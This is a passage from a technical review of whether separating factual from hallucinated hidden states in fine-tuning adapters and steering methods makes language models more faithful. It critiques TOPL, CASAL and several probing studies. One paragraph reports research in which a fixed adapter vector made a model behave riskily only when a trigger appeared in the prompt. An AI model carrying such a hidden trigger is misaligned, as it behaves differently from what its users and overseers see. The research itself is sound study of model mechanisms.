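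The gap between 73% and 37% overstates what the geometric measures add, because a rule that always chose version 1 would have been right in 67% of the 126 comparisons behind the 73%. The measures were right in only seven more, and that difference comes entirely from Wide ResNet-50, the one design for which they favoured version 2. The 37% for ImageNet accuracy covers all 20 designs, including the six for which the measures did not favour either version. On the 126 comparisons alone, ImageNet accuracy would have been right about 32% of the time.

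Predictions from other measures, such as neural collapse and the number of directions in which a class varies, were about as accurate, at 62% to 76%. The results therefore give stronger support to the general idea that compressed classes transfer badly than to these two measures in particular. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the published weights, which differ in many aspects of training at once.

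### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can reduce a network's accuracy on unfamiliar images even if it starts with excellent features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the final classifier and leaves the features unchanged. Averaged over ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning had higher in-distribution accuracy than linear probing (85% versus 83%) but lower out-of-distribution accuracy (59% versus 66%).

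They explain the loss with a linear model, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the model computes

output = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

The pretrained feature is already ideal, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, but the new classifier weight v starts at 0. Every training example has x₂ = 0.

Linear probing changes only v. It reaches v = 1, and the model is then correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is always 0 in training and so b₂ has no effect on the error. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1, which gives

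b₁ ≈ 1.27, v ≈ 0.79, b₂ = 1

The model now fits the training examples exactly, since 0.79 × 1.27 is 1. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. Fine-tuning stretched the feature in the direction that occurs in training, so the classifier weight v only had to rise to 0.79 to fit the examples. The direction that never occurs in training still needs a weight of 1.

In this example, linear probing before fine-tuning avoids the distortion because it sets v to 1, which makes the error zero, so fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, linear probing followed by fine-tuning was more accurate than fine-tuning alone, by about 10 percentage points out of distribution and 1 point in distribution. Fine-tuning alone still beat linear probing alone when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

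Newer results suggest that the harm also depends on the model. Chou and colleagues' study includes three vision transformers, each in two versions. One keeps the pretrained features frozen and trains only a linear classifier for ImageNet, while the other fine-tunes the whole network. Fine-tuning lowered both geometric measures in all three models, yet the frozen version did better in 12 of 27 comparisons and the fine-tuned version in 14, with one tie. The frozen version did better on seven of the nine datasets for the smallest transformer but on only one for the largest.

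TOPL has one cause of the distortion problem, because it trains a new classification head together with the adapters. It then discards the head, so a poorly fitted head can't harm its summaries, but any distortion of the hidden states remains. The example's arithmetic doesn't apply exactly to TOPL, because a LoRA adapter's matrix A starts out random, which means the adapter can also change the output for directions that never occur in training.

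Whether separation helps an image model therefore depends on the data used to measure it and on how narrowly training has fitted the classes. Large gaps between classes on the shifted images accompany low error on those images, but on the training images they may only mean that the network has discarded differences useful for later tasks. A high LoRA-A score on FAVA could reflect either a useful distinction or this kind of narrow fit. Labelled tokens from AggreFact summaries would help distinguish the two, as would measuring how much variation the adapters leave within the factual tokens, since text generation still depends on those differences.

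## Whether separation causes more faithful output

Separation could predict faithful output without causing it. The LoRA-A score would be a useful *predictor* if developers could use it to pick the training method that gives the most faithful output, whatever the reason. Separation would be a *by-product* if something else, such as training on token labels, both made the output more faithful and separated factual from hallucinated tokens. It would be a *cause* if changing the separation alone changed how faithful the output is.

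Testing whether separation is a cause of faithful output or a by-product would require an intervention, such as reducing the separation in TOPL's adapters while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Separation would be a cause if the summaries became less faithful, and a by-product if they stayed as faithful as before. *Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining a probe with *steering* (adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs), which is a stricter test than probing alone.

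### The adapter as conditional steering

Huang and colleagues explain TOPL by comparing LoRA with *conditional steering*, a technique that adds a fixed vector to a hidden state with a strength that depends on the hidden state itself. With a rank of 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, and the adapted module computes

h′ = Wh + s(a · h)b

The number a · h measures how far the hidden state h points along a learned direction a. The adapter adds s(a · h)b, where s is LoRA's scaling factor, 2 as before. At rank 4, it adds four such terms.

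Suppose hidden states have only two entries. The first measures how well the token agrees with the source document, and the second how strongly later layers will favour wording that the source supports. Let W leave its input unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.5). The source says "November":

| Token | Hidden state h | a · h | Adapter adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "November" (factual) | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.6 | (0, 0.6) | (0.6, 1.6) |
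| "October" (hallucinated) | (−0.4, 1.0) | −0.4 | (0, −0.4) | (−0.4, 0.6) |

The two tokens started with the same second entry and now differ by 1.0, so a classifier can tell them apart more easily. But the adapter has pushed "October" away from faithful wording, the opposite of a correction. With b = (0, −0.5), it would push "October" towards faithful wording and "November" away from it. TOPL's training objective doesn't favour either version, because the classification head learns at the same time and can use the second entry with either sign. The objective therefore explains why A separates the tokens, but not why the merged model should write better.

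The comparison with conditional steering is also inexact. In the version Huang and colleagues write out, the steering strength is (a · h)², which is never negative, so both tokens would move in the same direction. LoRA's strength is a · h, which can be positive or negative.

To prevent the error, the adapter also has to act at the preceding word, "in", before there is a month to compare with the source. The training labels mark "in" as factual whichever month follows it.

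### Scaling the steering directions

To test the role of B, Huang and colleagues merged the trained adapters into the model and then added a further push to the modules where A separated the tokens well:

push = λ × (difference between the class averages, passed through B)

B's input has the same dimension as A's output, so the averages must be those of A's outputs. In the example, the averages differ by 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, and the push is λ(0, 0.5). Every token receives the same push, whether factual or hallucinated.

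As λ went from negative to positive, the factuality of TOPL's summaries first rose and then fell. Huang and colleagues conclude that B contains directions that lead towards factual text, and that pushing too far along them damages the output. SFT's summaries changed much less.

Almost any vector will harm the text if it is long enough, in either direction, so TOPL's curve could peak at λ = 0 even if its direction were meaningless. A peak at a clearly positive λ, with a score above the merged model's, would be better evidence. Random vectors of the same length would make a good control.

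Comparing the methods also requires a common scale. The length of the push at a given λ depends on the size of B and on the gap between the averages of A's outputs, so SFT's curve could be flat because its push was shorter.

SOPL and DPO also responded clearly to scaling, despite their low LoRA-A scores. DPO's response is surprising, given its tiny learning rate. The response was much weaker when Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a model already trained with SFT instead of on the instruction-tuned model. They infer that steerability can depend on the starting model and the course of training.

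A clear response to B therefore doesn't require strong separation in A. A clear response also isn't associated with more faithful summaries, since SFT responded weakly but scored higher on OOD factuality than SOPL and DPO.

### Does A decide when to steer?

Huang and colleagues reply that the adapter must both learn a good direction and apply it at the right moments. They propose that A controls when the direction is applied. On their account, SOPL and DPO learn usable directions but apply them indiscriminately, while TOPL applies them selectively. This explanation fits the results, but they never change A alone in their experiments.

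Research on other fine-tuning tasks suggests a rival explanation, that the adapter adds much the same vector at every token. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 12B. In one task, they trained the model to prefer risky or safe options, then tested whether it could describe its own attitude to risk. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the vectors lay close to a single line.

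On the risk task, a single trained vector, the same for every prompt, did at least as well as the adapter. A fixed vector also taught the model to act riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, because later attention layers made the behaviour depend on the trigger. So a model can behave conditionally even if the adapter's own contribution never varies. These tasks don't involve factuality, though, and the adapters' vectors could still differ in length and sign from token to token.

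A constant push could explain TOPL's gain too. In the example, if two thirds of the tokens are factual, the average of a · h is about 0.27, so the adapter pushes towards faithful wording on average even though it pushes "October" the wrong way. The document supports most of what Qwen writes, so the average push during generation might well be positive.

One could test this by replacing A's output at every token with its average over many tokens. Each token in the example would then receive a push of (0, 0.27). If TOPL's summaries stayed as faithful, the timing would not matter, and A's separation would be a by-product. If the gain disappeared, something about the variation in A's output would matter. To test whether it is separation, one could remove only the part of A's output that distinguishes factual from hallucinated tokens.

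A test in the other direction would give SOPL better timing by adding the steering vector from SOPL's B to the model in proportion to a factuality score computed from TOPL's A. A second version would add the same vector at a constant strength equal to the first version's average. If Huang and colleagues are right, the timed version should produce more faithful output.

### Evidence from labels and layers

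Huang and colleagues also varied the labels in TOPL's training data, which changes what the adapter can learn to separate. These are the settings for Qwen3-8B:

| Setting | Labelled tokens | Share labelled factual | Effect on factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.40 million | 49.5% | Reference |
| Mostly hallucinated | 1.43 million | 32.9% | Little change from balanced |
| Mostly factual | 1.38 million | 65.8% | Little change from balanced |
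| Dense balanced | 1.82 million | 50.0% | Reference for the next row |
| Factual only | 1.95 million | 100% | Much worse than dense balanced |
| Random labels | 2.91 million | 49.8% | Still better than no fine-tuning |

The ratio of factual to hallucinated tokens hardly matters, but the model needs examples of both. Training on factual tokens alone did much worse than training on a balanced mixture, even with slightly more data, so TOPL can't work simply by exposing the model to more correct text.

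Training with only "factual" labels worked badly, which is also mild evidence against constant steering. With these labels, the adapter can lower its loss by moving all tokens in the same direction, towards whatever the classification head classifies as factual. This is close to constant steering. However, the head starts untrained and is trained on no hallucinated tokens in this setting, so the direction it learns may have nothing to do with factuality.

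Qwen's improvement with random labels must come from something other than the labels. When random labels are split evenly, no classifier can do better on new tokens than predicting a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), so the adapter has nothing general to learn about factuality. Huang and colleagues relate the improvement to earlier findings that Qwen models are robust to spurious training signals. On Llama and Gemma, as described earlier, informative labels clearly matter.

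The labels could still be a common cause of separation and more faithful output. Real labels train the adapter to separate factual from hallucinated tokens, and they might also improve the writing by another route, such as making the model attend more to the source document. Randomising the labels removes both effects, so it can't show whether the separation itself improves the writing.

Huang and colleagues compared sliding windows of adapted layers, including sizes of 3, 6 and 12, and found that the middle layers did best. They suggest that adapting the final layers adds little because those layers are closely tied to choosing the next word, so training them as a classifier may disrupt the model's writing. TOPL's advantage over TLDR, which puts adapters in every layer, could therefore come from not adapting the final layers, regardless of how well either method separates factual from hallucinated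 tokens.

The same windows could provide a much better test than the comparison of four methods, because they were all trained on token labels but led to different amounts of improvement. Calculating the LoRA-A score for each window would show whether separation predicts factuality when the training objective stays the same. The analysis would have to account for depth, since separation is generally stronger in later layers.

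### When steering fails

Outside TOPL, several studies have found a direction that predicts errors and then tried to steer along it. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They trained probes to predict wrong answers and used the difference between the class averages as a steering direction. They added it at one layer, at the last position before the answer, with three positive and three negative strengths. Steering did not correct any of the models' original wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

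Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may accompany hallucination without contributing to it, or the intervention may have been too crude, since it changed only one layer at one position. Their results don't distinguish between the two.

The test was also hard to pass. If a model never learned who won a particular match, pushing it towards "correct" cannot supply the name. The probes were also fairly weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five largest models the model's own confidence predicted errors better than the probes did. A rate of exactly zero is still strange, because Qwen2.5-7B alone missed about 180 questions and one would expect almost any disturbance to turn a few wrong answers into right ones by luck. Counting how many answers changed at all would show whether the push was too weak to matter or so strong that it ruined the text.

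*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in a model with 3 million parameters, trained to solve arithmetic puzzles in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including dead ends. By the end of this text, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues steered the model along the probe directions, along differences between class averages, and along vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None of these consistently improved the answers, and weak separation can't explain that result.

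*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes a closer parallel to TOPL. One of its seven ways of choosing a steering direction was an adapter derived from a classifier, which had no reliable effect on new questions. The tests were very small. The best result, from an adapter trained with rewards, was 23 correct out of 48 attempts, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 without steering.

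### Separation that does not reach the output

*TruthLens* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that describe images, offers a possible reason why models may not use information that can be read from their hidden states. The researchers had three models caption 5,000 photographs and labelled each object mentioned in the captions as real or hallucinated. The hidden states in the last layer separated the two kinds of object clearly, but the probabilities the models gave to the same words separated them only weakly, with AUROCs of about 0.64.

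Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to the output step. They took the difference v between the average hidden states for real and hallucinated objects and measured how much of it the unembedding matrix W passes on:

ratio = length of Wv / (overall size of W × length of v)

The ratios are between 0.015 and 0.024, which they describe as consistently small. But a random direction in a space with d dimensions would give a ratio of about 1/√d:

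| Model | Measured ratio | Expected for a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0237 | 0.0156 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0203 | 0.0167 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 0.0154 | 0.0156 |

The output step passes on the truthfulness direction at least about as well as a random one, so these ratios don't show that the step blocks the signal. The direction could still have little effect on which word the model picks. For example, if it raised every word's score equally, softmax would leave the probabilities unchanged.

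Wu and colleagues then trained the models to express the signal through the probability of a special token that they almost never produce, at the point where the model predicts an object. The training targets correspond to a log probability of −18 for real objects and −28 for hallucinated ones, both so low that the token practically never appears in a caption. A penalty kept the rest of the predictions close to the original. On the same kind of photographs, the AUROC of this signal was between 0.91 and 0.93 across five models.

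After training, the signal was easy to read at the output, but LLaVA-1.5-7B was no better at answering questions about which objects were present (it scored 85.67 on the POPE benchmark, against 85.76 before). Training can evidently make the difference between true and false statements easier to read from a model's output without making its answers more accurate. The penalty was meant to prevent changes in the model's behaviour, so this result doesn't rule out that separation could help.

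The signal did help when the model received it as text. Wu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B its own caption and a list of the suspicious words, and asked it to remove anything the image didn't support. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 14.8% to 12.2%, and the share of captions with at least one such object fell from 49.4% to 43.8%. The revised captions still mentioned almost as many of the real objects. Asking for the same revision without the list would show how much of the improvement came from the signal.

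### Building the contrast into the weights

The best evidence that separation can change behaviour comes from a method called CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning). Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer each question ten times. They called a question *known* if at least seven answers were right and *unknown* if at least seven were wrong. At the last token of the question, in layer 16, they calculated the average hidden state for each group and set new targets:

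target for a known question = h + 4 × (known average − unknown average)

target for an unknown question = h + 4 × (unknown average − known average)

They then trained part of that layer to produce the targets. If it produced them exactly, the gap between the two averages would grow ninefold, while the spread within each group would stay the same. The training objective involves only hidden states, so it never rewards the model for writing particular words.

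Yang and colleagues report that this cut hallucination by about 30–40% on several question sets. They count any answer to an unknown question as a hallucination unless it contains a phrase such as "cannot confirm", so the reduction comes from more refusals rather than more correct answers.

The effect carried over to new data. After training on TriviaQA questions from Wikipedia, the model answered 32.4% of unknown questions from the web, down from 50.7%. They also trained on TriviaQA and tested on a different collection, EntityQA:

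| Training method | Unknown questions answered | Known questions refused | Known questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores the model's own answers. CASAL's last two figures add up to more than 100% because the scoring searches for phrases, and one response can contain both a refusal phrase and the right answer. The result without training is uncertain because the figures for EntityQA repeat some of those for TriviaQA's web questions, but the comparison between the trained models doesn't depend on that result.

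CASAL also separated known from unknown questions most clearly of the four methods, so the method with the best separation again had the best OOD result. This comparison has the same weakness as the TOPL one, because only CASAL trained directly for separation. GRPO came within about one percentage point of CASAL on unknown questions, which suggests that a model can learn to refuse them without being trained directly for separation.

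During CASAL's training, separation closely tracked the fall in hallucination (R² = 0.945). Yang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The correlation is weak evidence of cause because training changes both, so they would probably be correlated even if separation had no effect on hallucination. The intervention is more convincing, because changing the hidden states of one layer changed what the model wrote.

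### What the successful interventions have in common

CASAL had an easier task than Roy and colleagues' steering experiments on trivia. To stop hallucinations, CASAL only had to make the model refuse, which it could already do, whereas the steering had to produce the right answer to a question the model had missed.

Steering can also work when the right answer is in the prompt. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B as it chose actions on live websites from a list in the prompt. In 32.6% of cases, the model invented an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. A probe predicted these errors before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along a probe direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and broke 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, invented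 actions would fall from about 33 in every 100 to about 10.

| Study | What the model had to produce | Where it could come from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | The right answer to a trivia question it had missed | The model's memory, if it was there | 0% corrected |
| Nwadike and colleagues | The solution to an arithmetic puzzle | Further search | No consistent gain |
| Aghzal and colleagues | An action from a list | The prompt | 85% corrected, 7% broken |
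| Yang and colleagues | A refusal | A response the model already knew | About 30–40% less hallucination |

Summarisation resembles the website task because the document in the prompt contains "November", so it is more plausible that separation plays a causal role in TOPL than the trivia results suggest. But steering on the website task lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. A direction can affect the output on familiar prompts and fail to do so on unfamiliar ones. Even if TOPL's separation were shown to improve summaries of FAVA's passages, that wouldn't explain its results on AggreFact.

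The studies also chose their layers differently. Roy and colleagues steered mainly at the layer where their probe worked best. Yang and colleagues first tried steering at many layers and picked the one where it reduced hallucination without harming correct answers. So they had found that the direction affected the model's behaviour at that layer before they increased the separation there.

The last difference is that CASAL moves the hidden states for known and unknown questions in opposite directions, whereas ordinary steering usually adds the same vector for every question. Yang and colleagues found that both methods reduced hallucination, but ordinary steering lowered accuracy far more on questions the model could answer. At layer 30, it cut that accuracy from about 90% to about 10%. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that a model benefits from selective steering, though ordinary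 steering did the most damage in late layers, well after the layer CASAL changes.

A variant of CASAL could test whether separation itself makes output more faithful. It would push the hidden states for known and unknown questions apart by the same distance as CASAL does, but along a random direction. A probe could then separate the two groups almost perfectly. If the model refused no more unknown questions than it did before this training, separation would help only along directions that the later layers already use, and an AUROC can't identify those directions.
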